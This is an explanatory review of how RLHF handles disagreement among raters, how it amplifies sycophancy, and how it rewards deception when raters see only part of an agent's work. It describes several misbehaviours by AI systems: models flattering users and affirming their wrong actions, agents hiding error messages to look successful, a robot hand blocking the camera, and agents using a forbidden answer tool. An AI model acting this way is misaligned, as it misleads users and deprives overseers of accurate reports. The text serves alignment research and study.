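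About half of the ideas in the public constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution, using AI feedback based on the written principles. The two models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias across nine categories.

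The process did not settle the public's disagreements, however. Polis identified two groups of participants who voted differently, and the researchers left out statements that divided the groups. People who agree that a chatbot should be impartial may still disagree about which answer on abortion is impartial, and the trained model has to give one answer. The researchers also decided whom to invite, which statements to start the discussion with, which to remove and how to word the final principles.

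In a related 2025 exercise, described in *Collective alignment*, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to value-laden questions. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings mostly agreed with the Model Spec. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes and adopted some of them. Asking about particular answers reveals conflicts that questions about general principles can miss, but OpenAI still chose which disagreements to act on.

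### Who should choose the rule

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should treat whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine their answers as problems of collective decision-making. Voting theory has long studied these questions, and developers who ignore it will still answer them unintentionally.

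The theory narrows the choice of rule but does not settle it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues favour maximal lotteries because they are the only rule involving chance that satisfies the main conditions of Arrow's theorem, which shows that no ordinary voting rule can satisfy them all. Kim and colleagues start from proportionality and derive a rule that gives a different answer in the colour example. Both arguments are valid, but they conflict because majority rule and proportional shares are different ideas of fairness. Mathematicians can prove that a developer cannot have both, but they have no special authority to decide which one to give up.

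Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same theorems. The paper argues that because no voting rule is uniquely right, governments should make developers disclose the rule they use, and developers should build models for particular groups of users instead of one for everybody. Choosing the rule by public vote, though seemingly more democratic, would require another rule for that vote and a decision about who can take part. Leaving the choice to developers avoids this regress but gives a few companies a great deal of influence over what hundreds of millions of people read.

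Disclosure seems the easiest part of this to defend, because it is useful whichever rule is right. A developer can now change the winner during data cleaning, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. Developers also don't need to use one rule for everything. Sampling in proportion to people's preferences makes sense for naming characters in stories, but it makes little sense for advice on chest pain.

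### Questions that should not go to a vote

Every method that preserves disagreement also preserves raters' mistakes. If 30% of raters believe a false claim, a proportional policy will repeat it up to 30% of the time, and a calibrated set of reward models will include some that prefer it. Majority rule does better only when most raters are right.

This is a practical concern, because errors in the answers contributed to some of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In the test with answers about the sky, two of the six answers were also factually wrong, so a policy that chose evenly among them gave a false explanation a third of the time.

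A developer therefore has to separate facts from values before choosing a rule, and settle the facts with evidence. Many questions contain both. Evidence can show whether a vaccine causes a certain side effect, but whether a school should require the vaccine depends partly on how people weigh freedom against risk. Even if a chatbot only presents several reasonable views, someone has to decide which views are reasonable. Halpern and colleagues suggest that for some sensitive topics a neutral answer or a refusal is better than trying to mirror the population, though they warn that an answer that looks neutral can still be slanted by its framing.

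### What deployed systems use

Leading developers have not publicly reported training a released chatbot with distributional preference learning, MaxMin-RLHF, Nash learning, calibrated reward sets or proportional alignment, but they publish too little about their training to rule it out. Most of these methods need data that developers seldom collect, such as several judgments per pair of responses or a record of who made each judgment, and several require training extra models.

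Public input has had a small, documented effect. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it added a principle about respecting disability rights to the model's constitution and credited the Collective Constitutional AI research. OpenAI's public input exercise also led to changes in its Model Spec.

The most common form of pluralism in use is customization by the user, which requires no change to the reward model. ChatGPT, for example, lets users write custom instructions asking for a certain tone or point of view, and it can remember details from earlier conversations. This lets the model adapt to a view the user chooses, so the developer doesn't have to guess which group the user belongs to. But Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that models told to adopt a particular group's viewpoint often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers. Customization also helps only users who know what to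 ask for, and a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant won't know to ask about it.

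## How raters' liking for agreement is amplified

Methods that preserve disagreement don't correct a bias that most raters share. The best-studied such bias is a liking for answers that agree with the user, which can make a trained model sycophantic. For example, a user might ask whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, adding that they think so but aren't sure. The correct answer is no. If raters slightly prefer the answer yes, a strongly trained model may give that answer nearly every time.

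In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how this happens, using the muscle question as one example. They call a reply sycophantic if it endorses a false belief that the user has revealed, either openly or through a loaded question. They exclude mistakes that the model would have made whatever the user believed.

### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) provides earlier evidence that people reward agreement. Sharma and colleagues labelled features of the answers in Anthropic's helpfulness data and used logistic regression to find which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. People also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal, but agreement gave an answer an extra advantage that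 could tip the choice when the user was wrong.

A later analysis suggests the bias is smaller and less consistent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined Anthropic's data, Community Alignment and votes from Chatbot Arena (LM Arena's former name), using a grader that took into account whether the user's claim was valid. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. Much of the apparent preference for flattery may therefore be a preference for agreement when the user is right. This is harmless if the reward model can distinguish valid claims from invalid ones, but otherwise it will reward agreement with both.

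Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might choose agreement over truth. The rater may find the agreeing answer kinder or more supportive, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may share the user's false belief and think the agreeing answer is correct. The second case is an example of undue approval, which an answer would lose if the rater knew all the relevant facts. Fact-checking would help in that case, but a rater who likes an answer for its warmth despite knowing it is wrong would need different instructions.

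If shared misconceptions matter a lot, people who rate answers to their own questions should reward sycophancy more than people who rate answers to a stranger's. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it. If they are right, feedback from users would be riskier than feedback from paid raters, even though users know better what they wanted.

### How a small preference grows

The reward model turns the raters' bias into a difference in scores. For a given prompt, each agreeing answer can be paired with each correcting answer, and each pair has log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average of these log-odds equals the mean reward for agreeing minus the mean reward for correcting. A difference of 0.5, for example, corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing answer 62% of the time. The bias needn't favour either side of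 a debate, since a reward model can learn to score agreement higher from a dataset where half the users believe one thing and half believe the opposite.

Training then acts on that gap. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Since the best policy reweights the starting model's answers by exp(η · r), its rate of agreement is E[A · exp(η · r)] / E[exp(η · r)]. Subtracting the starting rate, E[A], gives the result that Shapira and colleagues prove:

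Change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(η · r)) / E[exp(η · r)]

Cov is the covariance. The covariance and the average are both computed over the starting model's answers to one prompt. The denominator is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that agreeing answers tend to have larger values of exp(η · r).

When η is small, exp(η · r) is close to 1 + η · r, and the change in agreement is roughly η · Cov(A, r). Agreement then rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

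Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief in 30% of its answers, and those answers earn 0.5 more reward than answers that correct it. At η = 1, exp(η · r) is 1.65 for agreeing answers and 1 for correcting ones, and the average is 1.19. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.65, or about 0.136. Dividing the covariance by the average gives a rise of 11 percentage points, to 41%. At η = 4, the same reward gap raises agreement to 76%.

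The table gives this example in its first row and varies it in the other two.

| Starting rate of agreement | Raters who choose the agreeing answer | η = 1 | η = 4 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62% | 41% | 76% | 98% |
| 1% | 62% | 2% | 7% | 60% |
| 30% | 52% | 32% | 37% | 49% |

A weak bias in the data can still raise agreement substantially if training is strong enough. In the last row, raters are almost evenly split, but agreement rises from 30% to 49%.

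The middle row shows a model that is fairly sure of the facts and rarely agrees with the false belief. Shapira and colleagues point out that amplification almost disappears when the starting model nearly always gives the same kind of answer, because the reward has little variation to act on. But this protection weakens as η grows. A model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time still agrees less than 10% of the time at η = 4, but 60% of the time at η = 10. Only a model that never agrees to begin with is completely safe, because its probability of agreeing stays at zero whatever it is multiplied by.

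The simpler condition about average scores can also mislead. Shapira and colleagues prove that raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons and still give it a lower average reward. Suppose nine-tenths of the agreeing answers beat a correcting answer 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of the comparisons, but its average score is about 0.09 lower because the fawning answers score so badly. Very weak training would slightly reduce agreement, as a developer who checked only the average scores would expect. But agreement rises from 30% to 37% at η = 1 and reaches 66% at η = 4, because training drops the fawning answers and keeps the more tasteful ones.

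All this assumes unlimited data and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. The link from ratings to rewards also assumes that people's choices fit a single scale, which they often don't. When they don't, a rater bias that is large compared with the reward model's errors still predicts the sign of the average gap, but a small bias may not.

### Tests on open reward models

To find out whether real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from existing tests and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested an answer but admitted being unsure, and in others the user challenged the model's first reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

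For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. Open reward models trained on human comparisons then scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers written to support the user scored higher on average. The proportion was slightly higher when the user challenged the first reply, and it was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

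These reward models scored correction above agreement on most prompts, but did the reverse on a large minority. Style may explain some of that minority. The instructions that produced agreement may also have produced a warmer or more confident tone, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. In at least one prompt, the user asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, so there was no false belief to correct. Commercial developers often use much larger reward models, so the figure might not apply to their products.

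A second experiment tested whether the score gap predicts behaviour. The researchers sampled N answers from a model that had not been through RLHF and kept the one with the highest reward, instead of training a policy. Raising N also pushes harder towards high reward, but the selection depends only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the gaps. If 30% of answers agree and every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, the highest-scoring of four answers will agree 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴).

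The score gaps measured earlier predicted the direction of the change. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This was a fair test of the prediction because the gaps came from answers written by different models.

Shapira and colleagues also compared the same starting model with a version trained by PPO, and the trained version was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. This is the paper's most direct before-and-after evidence, but it comes from a single pair of models.

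### A penalty for agreement

One way to stop the amplification is to subtract a fixed amount, λ, from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive λ by finding the policy closest, in KL divergence, to the one RLHF would usually produce, among policies that agree no more often than the starting model.

Let m₁ be the average of exp(η · r) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over its correcting ones. Ordinary RLHF multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. The penalty multiplies them by exp(−η · λ). To leave the odds where they started, the two factors must cancel:

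λ = (1/η) · log(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, no penalty is needed because agreement wouldn't rise. In the example with the 0.5 gap, m₁/m₀ is exp(0.5 · η), so the penalty is 0.5 at every η. This removes the advantage of agreeing, so agreement stays at 30%. RLHF can still make some correcting answers more likely than others, and likewise for agreeing answers, so any effects on clarity or tone remain.

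The correction only prevents agreement from rising, so a model that was already sycophantic stays sycophantic. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would also take too much computation, so the researchers propose a single value that stops agreement from rising on average. Agreement could still rise on some prompts, as long as it falls on others.

The larger difficulty is that training needs a reliable way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest asking a language model to judge, training a small classifier, or using a signal from the model's internal activity. But an answer can endorse a belief without saying so, for instance by mentioning only the evidence for it, and such answers are hard to distinguish from neutral ones.

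Suppose the detector misses a tenth of the agreeing answers in the example, and these missed answers make up 3% of all the starting model's answers. With a penalty of 0.5, they grow to 19% of the total at η = 4 and to 82% at η = 10. The penalty would then have replaced open agreement with the kind that is hardest to notice. Because the penalty applies only where the user is wrong, the developer must also know which beliefs are false, and for many of the questions people ask chatbots, nobody knows this in advance.

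Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when the reward was used to select the best of N answers. It remains to be tested whether Shapira and colleagues' more precise correction preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, fully released on 25 April 2025, is the best-documented case of a sycophantic model reaching the public. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

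The update's new reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, could have outweighed the primary reward signal. In a hypothetical example, the primary reward scores a correction 1 point above agreement, while user feedback scores agreement 2 points above a correction. If user feedback has 20% of the weight, the correction leads by 0.4 points. Raising that weight to 40%, without changing either reward, puts agreement ahead by 0.2 points, and the covariance result then predicts that further training will increase agreement.

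Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations gave favourable results, and users seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare the results. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its changed tone and style, but nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. Although the company had researchers working on related problems, its release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' unease against the positive results and released the model.

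The A/B tests were unlikely to settle the matter, because they relied partly on the same user ratings that OpenAI had just added to training. Only the expert testers gave a warning that didn't depend on whether users liked the answers.

Over the following weekend, OpenAI monitored how people used the new version, and by Sunday it had decided to act. To reduce the effect immediately, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its longer account, it promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

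The case fits the theory well, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the update with and without the user-feedback signal.

### How often chatbots side with users

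Many people ask chatbots about quarrels with friends or relatives, where the right answer is less clear than it is for a question about muscle and fat. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They call it social sycophancy when a model affirms users too readily, including their actions and self-image.

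Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and reported that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The 49% is a gap in percentage points, although the wording suggests a relative increase, such as from 40% to 60%. On 3,027 requests for advice, people affirmed the user's action 39% of the time. In the team's 2025 preprint, the models' rates ranged from 77% to 94%, with an average of about 87%. The gap is therefore 48 points, and the models affirmed users more than twice as often as people did. The reported 49% is close to the average gap across the study's three sets of prompts, which had gaps of 48, 51 and 47 points.

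The 51% is how often the models sided with the poster on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged that every one of these posters did. The rate ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. The 47% is how often models endorsed statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

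These rates exclude replies that took no explicit position. In the advice set, such replies made up more than half of each model's replies and 68% of the human ones. When all replies are counted, GPT-5 explicitly affirmed the user 39% of the time, compared with 12% for people. Two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did so about as often as people. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on whether replies that just answer the question are counted, but with them included, most models still affirmed users more often than people did.

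The human replies came from highly rated Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, who have no stake in the user's life and may be blunter than a friend. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a critic, Cheng and colleagues agree that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants, and expect different amounts of agreement in each role. They defend comparing chatbots with impartial strangers, arguing that many users think chatbots are impartial.

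Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. Those who talked to the supportive chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends.

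Participants also rated supportive replies 9–15% higher in quality. After the live chat, they said they were 13% more likely to use the supportive chatbot again for similar questions. If people show the same preference when they give feedback, a reward model trained on that feedback will favour the supportive reply, and the covariance result then applies.

However, the critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so it was not a neutral alternative. The experiments therefore show that people prefer being told they were right to being told they were wrong, but not that they prefer a flattering chatbot to an ordinary one, or that talking to a supportive chatbot leaves them worse off than talking to nobody.

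### Do users want more of it?

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) made both of those comparisons in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Their 1,500 participants each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much to give a stranger, and said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

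The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with those who decided alone. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% expected the chatbot to drive people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think this happened because even slanted advice contains useful facts and counterarguments, and because people who are used to flattery discount it. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the effect, but people still didn't end up further apart than without a chatbot.

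Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and weaker evidence suggested that they were less willing to use it again. This is consistent with the results in *Science* if approval rises as a chatbot moves from condemning people to supporting them, then falls when the support becomes excessive. Training on such ratings would push a model towards the most popular level of agreement, but not beyond it. That level may still be too high, and it may differ between an investment decision and a quarrel with a sister.

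Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. Their deliberately sycophantic version was much more sycophantic than the models companies were selling. This comparison covers only the first reply in each conversation, so it wouldn't detect a model that gives way after the user objects.

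### How much of this comes from RLHF

The two surveys of commercial models can't show how much of the sycophancy RLHF caused, because they tested finished products that had been through several kinds of training and didn't test the same models before human feedback. The starting model's own habits also matter. In the worked example, it agreed with the false belief 30% of the time before any reward model was involved, a habit it could have picked up from internet text or from the written answers it learned to imitate.

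Some causes of sycophancy lie outside training. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy by changing its instructions, and it has seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse, though it has no evidence that memory does so in general. To measure RLHF's share, a developer could train two copies of the same starting model, one on ordinary comparisons and the other on the same comparisons without those where a rater chose agreement with a false belief. Testing both copies without memory and under the same instructions would show how much those choices add to sycophancy.

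## How approval separates from quality when raters see only part of the work

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained the simulated robot hand described earlier to grasp objects by asking people which of two short video clips looked better. The hand learned to block the raters' view of an object instead of grasping it. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

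These raters had no bias towards a wrong answer, unlike raters who like being agreed with. They wanted the hand to grasp the object and rewarded the hand when it seemed to do so.

Users don't see much of the work that language models now do. A chatbot may read ten web pages and show the user one paragraph, and a coding assistant may run hundreds of commands before reporting that a program works. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF does under partial observability, where the rater sees some of what happened and has to guess the rest.

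### How a rater judges what they can't see

In their model, a complete run of an AI system, s, has a true value G(s) to the rater. The rater sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s|o), which assigns a probability to each run that might have produced it. The rater then values the observation at the average of G under that belief:

G_obs = Σ B(s|o) · G(s), summing over the possible runs s

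The rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the apparent value, G_obs, in place of the true value, G. A standard reward model treats those choices as if the rater had seen everything, so with unlimited comparisons it learns G_obs, up to a constant. Training then optimizes the policy for average G_obs instead of average G, and DPO has the same problem.

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. In a simplified version, a successful installation is worth 1, a failed one is worth −1, and 60% succeed. A failure normally leaves an error in the log. Suppressing errors lowers a run's value by 0.1, perhaps because later faults become harder to trace, but the rater doesn't know about this reduction. A rater who sees a clean log thinks there is a 90% chance that the installation succeeded, and so values the run at 0.9 ×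 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.80.

| | Errors shown | Errors hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a clean log | 60% | 100% |
| Apparent value | 0.6 × 0.80 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.08 | 0.80 |
| True value | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |

RLHF therefore favours hiding errors, which makes the agent look ten times as good and halves its true value.

A careful rater in this example could believe that a clean log means success 90% of the time. That belief is exactly right if the agent hides one in six errors, because 60% of runs then succeed and about 6.7% fail silently. Once training has taught the agent to hide every error, a clean log means success only 60% of the time. Even a rater who adjusts to this will prefer a clean log, which now has an expected value of 0.20, to a visible failure, which has a value of −1.

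Lang and colleagues note that apparent and true value would be equal if the rater knew exactly which policy had produced each run and reasoned perfectly about it. But such a rater could work out how good a policy was without looking at any logs.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater can value a run too highly or not highly enough. Lang and colleagues call the average amount by which a rater overvalues a policy's runs the overestimation error, E⁺, and the average amount by which the rater undervalues them the underestimation error, E⁻. Runs that the rater doesn't overvalue count as zero in E⁺, and likewise for E⁻. It follows that:

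apparent value − true value = E⁺ − E⁻

A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if it looks better to the rater (higher apparent value) and the rater overvalues it more (higher overestimation error).

A policy shows overjustification relative to a reference policy if its underestimation error is lower, meaning the rater undervalues it less, but its true value is also lower. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor and spends all of it going through last week's work in detail. The advisor learns more about that work, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

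Their main theorem compares a policy with the highest possible apparent value to one with the highest possible true value. If neither policy is best by both measures, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises apparent value and lowers true value, so the gap between them, E⁺ − E⁻, grows. This means that either E⁺ has risen or E⁻ has fallen. A rise in E⁺ together with the higher apparent value is called deceptive inflation, and a fall in E⁻ together with the lower true value is called overjustification. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that the gap must also grow by at least as much as the true value lost.

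In the installation example, hiding errors counts as deceptive inflation because it raises E⁺ from 0 to 0.76, as the rater mistakes every failure for a probable success. But E⁻ also falls, from 0.12 to 0.06, because a hidden penalty lowers the value of a successful run, bringing it closer to the rater's estimate. Since true value falls too, the policy also meets the definition of overjustification, even though it gives the rater no extra information. The formal definition is therefore broader than the PhD student story suggests.

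The proof assumes a single rater with fixed values, whose beliefs don't change as the policy changes. It also assumes that a given run always produces the same observation, that comparisons are unlimited, and that training finds the exact optimum without a KL penalty. Lang and colleagues admit that real people don't calculate expected values or choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, but they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

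They also assume that what the rater sees depends only on what happened, not directly on how the AI reports it. This leaves out an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely tells them the balance is growing. *RLHS* (2025) adds that the model omits what happens after the interaction, when a user acts on a false belief.

### Why more suspicion is not enough

In Lang and colleagues' full version of the installation task, the agent has installed a graphics driver and can then install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. Success is worth 10 and always shows up in the log. A visible failure is worth −5, and stopping after the driver is worth 0. Suppose a hidden failure is worth −6, because the rater also dislikes not being told. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either stopped or hid a failure.

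Hiding a failure improves the rating if the rater judges silence more favorably than a visible error. This happens when the rater thinks there is less than a 5/6 chance (about 83%) that silence means a hidden failure. If the rater thinks the chance is higher than that, there is no incentive to hide errors.

But a suspicious rater can cause a different problem, overjustification, in which the agent accepts a real loss to avoid looking as if it had hidden something. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so trying it loses 3.5 on average and the agent should stop. If the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, stopping looks worth −5.4, which is worse than trying. RLHF then favours trying the installation with errors visible.

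In another task, the agent has installed Python and can add NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the log shows only errors. A verbose setting also confirms success but fills the log with text that the rater would rather not see. Suppose success is worth 5 with default logging and 4 with verbose logging, failure is worth −1, and half of all attempts succeed. Installing NumPy with default logging is then the best choice, worth an average of 2.

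RLHF never leads to that choice, however much the rater trusts the agent. If the rater thinks the chance that silence means success is above 30%, RLHF favours skipping the installation, because the agent gets credit for silence without risking a visible failure. Below 30%, RLHF favours the verbose setting.

Lang and colleagues checked these switching points in simulated training, varying the rater's beliefs and the penalties. The results matched the predictions in every CUDA case and in all but four of the NumPy cases. The researchers also constructed examples in which training favours hiding bad luck, or accepting a penalty to reveal good luck, even though the policy had no control over the luck itself.

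### Modelling what the rater knows

Some of these mistakes could be corrected if the developer knew what the rater believed. Suppose a rater praises a clip in which the robot hand is only blocking the view. A developer who knew the rater thought the hand had grasped the object could treat the praise as evidence that grasping is good, as Lang and Forré (2025) point out in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*.

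The method Lang, Foote and colleagues propose does this by having the reward model treat each rating as evidence about the mix of runs the rater had in mind, rather than the run that took place. In the NumPy task, suppose the rater is 90% sure that silence means success, and so values a silent log at 4.5. Ratings of other logs, where the rater knows what happened, show that skipping NumPy is worth 0. The value x of a silent success must then satisfy 0.9 · x + 0.1 · 0 = 4.5, so x is 5, which is correct. The agent no longer gets credit for skipping the installation.

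The developer's estimate of the rater's beliefs need not be perfect. If the developer assumed 85% instead of 90%, the estimate of x would be about 5.3. The researchers prove more generally that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, if the ratings contain enough information to determine those values.

Even unlimited ratings often don't determine how much each outcome is worth. In the CUDA task, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. Both kinds of success are worth 10, but the ratings determine only the average of the two values, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each kind is. If the rater thinks they are equally likely, values of 20 for success with errors suppressed and 0 for success with errors shown would fit the ratings just as well. An agent trained on those values would hide errors,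 even though the developer had modelled the rater's beliefs perfectly.

The general condition uses a matrix B of the rater's beliefs, with a row for each observation and a column for each run. The ratings determine the product B · G up to a constant, where G lists the runs' true values. If B · G′ = 0, adding G′ to G therefore leaves every rating unchanged. Lang and colleagues also assume that a run's value is the sum of its states' values, which rules out any G′ that isn't such a sum. They call the set of remaining G′ the ambiguity. The ratings determine G up to a constant exactly when the only remaining G′ is zero, as in the NumPy task. Otherwise, a learner may pick values that fit all the ratings but lead to a bad policy, in some cases a worse one than ordinary RLHF would produce.

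### Testing the repair with a simulated rater

Lang and colleagues tried the repair on the CUDA and NumPy tasks, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. They fitted rewards to the rater's choice probabilities for 28 pairs of runs and then calculated the best policy for those rewards. They repeated each test ten times and always got the same policy.

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about silence | Truly best action | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with beliefs modelled |
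|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Install, errors shown | Install, errors hidden | Install, errors hidden |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Stop | Install, errors shown | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% success | Install, default log | Skip | Install, default log |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% success | Install, default log | Install, verbose log | Install, default log |

Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action in all four cases, and modelling the rater's beliefs corrected three of them. The researchers attribute the remaining failure, in one of the two CUDA cases, to ambiguity. The other CUDA case was also ambiguous, and they attribute the correct result there to luck. The tests show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but they involved no people or language models.

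With real raters, the developer would need to know the probability each person assigns to every possible run, and people don't form beliefs that detailed. Lang and Forré therefore use beliefs about features, such as whether a program works or how long its log is. They assume raters value a run by adding up its features, weighting each feature by how much they like it. Raters may misjudge a feature even after seeing the whole run, so this version also covers a mathematical proof too hard for them to check.

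Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible run can be written as a weighted sum of the features that raters believe they see in different observations. The simplified installation example does not meet this condition. Ratings of clean logs and visible errors are enough to work out the values of success and failure, so a learner that modelled the rater's beliefs would assign no benefit to hiding a failure. But those beliefs never account for the penalty for suppressing errors, so the learner could not learn that hiding errors is worse than showing them.

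The developer can use a belief model without the rater's exact list of features, as long as it leaves no ambiguity and can represent every combination of values and ratings that the rater's true model allows. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large pretrained AI model, but they have not tested this.

A developer could instead show raters more of the work, or let them ask the AI what happened. Asking helps only if the AI answers honestly, and training it to do so runs into a similar problem. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI trained on an engineer's verdicts to predict whether code is correct. If the engineer's mistakes follow a pattern the AI can learn, the AI scores highest by predicting the engineer's verdict, even when that verdict is wrong. They prove that, in that case,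 every AI capable enough to stay optimal when conditions change will predict the engineer's verdict instead of giving its own best estimate.

Flawless feedback during training doesn't guarantee honesty either. Suppose the engineer judges every training example correctly but would miss a subtle bug in later code. Reporting the truth and predicting the engineer's verdict earn the same reward throughout training, so rewards alone can't determine which strategy the AI learns. It may learn to predict the verdict, but it won't necessarily do so. This risk applies to training methods that depend only on behaviour and don't favour any one of the strategies that score equally well.

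### Does deception require intent?

Lang and colleagues draw on a definition of deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. In their model, that pursuit consists only of training for higher apparent value. The model doesn't represent intentions, so calling an agent "deceptive" doesn't imply that it means to fool anyone.

Selection by reward is enough to produce the behaviour. Suppose the agent in the simplified example starts out hiding errors in 1% of runs by chance. Hiding errors raises apparent value by 0.72, so the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of hiding by exp(0.72 · η). The agent then hides errors in 27% of runs at η = 5 and in 93% at η = 10. This result holds even if the agent doesn't know that a rater exists. Likewise, the robot hand's training began with random movements, and rewarding those that looked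 like grasping was enough to teach it to block the view.

Some researchers reserve "deception" for systems that intend to deceive. *AI Deception* (2025) describes a narrower case, in which developers deliberately train an agent to manipulate an observer's beliefs. If deception required intent, deceptive inflation would need another name, but the theorem would still hold. The rater would still have a false belief, and training would still reward the policy for causing it.

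Intent matters more for predicting what a model will do next. If an agent has only picked up a habit of suppressing error messages, it may become harmless once the log records everything, but an agent that reasons about what its grader can see might look for something else the grader can't see. Some evidence suggests that training can make a model more sensitive to its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that late in training, a model's willingness to lie depended much more on what it believed its grader rewarded than it did early in training.

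### Tests of the theory

Li and colleagues trained small language-model agents with rewards that depended on their results, not on how they got them. An automatic system scored the results instead of human raters. In a search task, the agents had access to a forbidden tool that revealed the answers. They almost never used it before training, but used it almost every time after being trained only for correct answers.

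This supports the idea that agents learn in training to exploit whatever the score leaves out. It is weaker evidence for deceptive inflation, because the agents usually didn't pass off the tool's answers as the results of an ordinary search. In a role-playing task where agents could admit or conceal a mistake or a hidden motive, training on the task reward made one model more deceptive and two less so.

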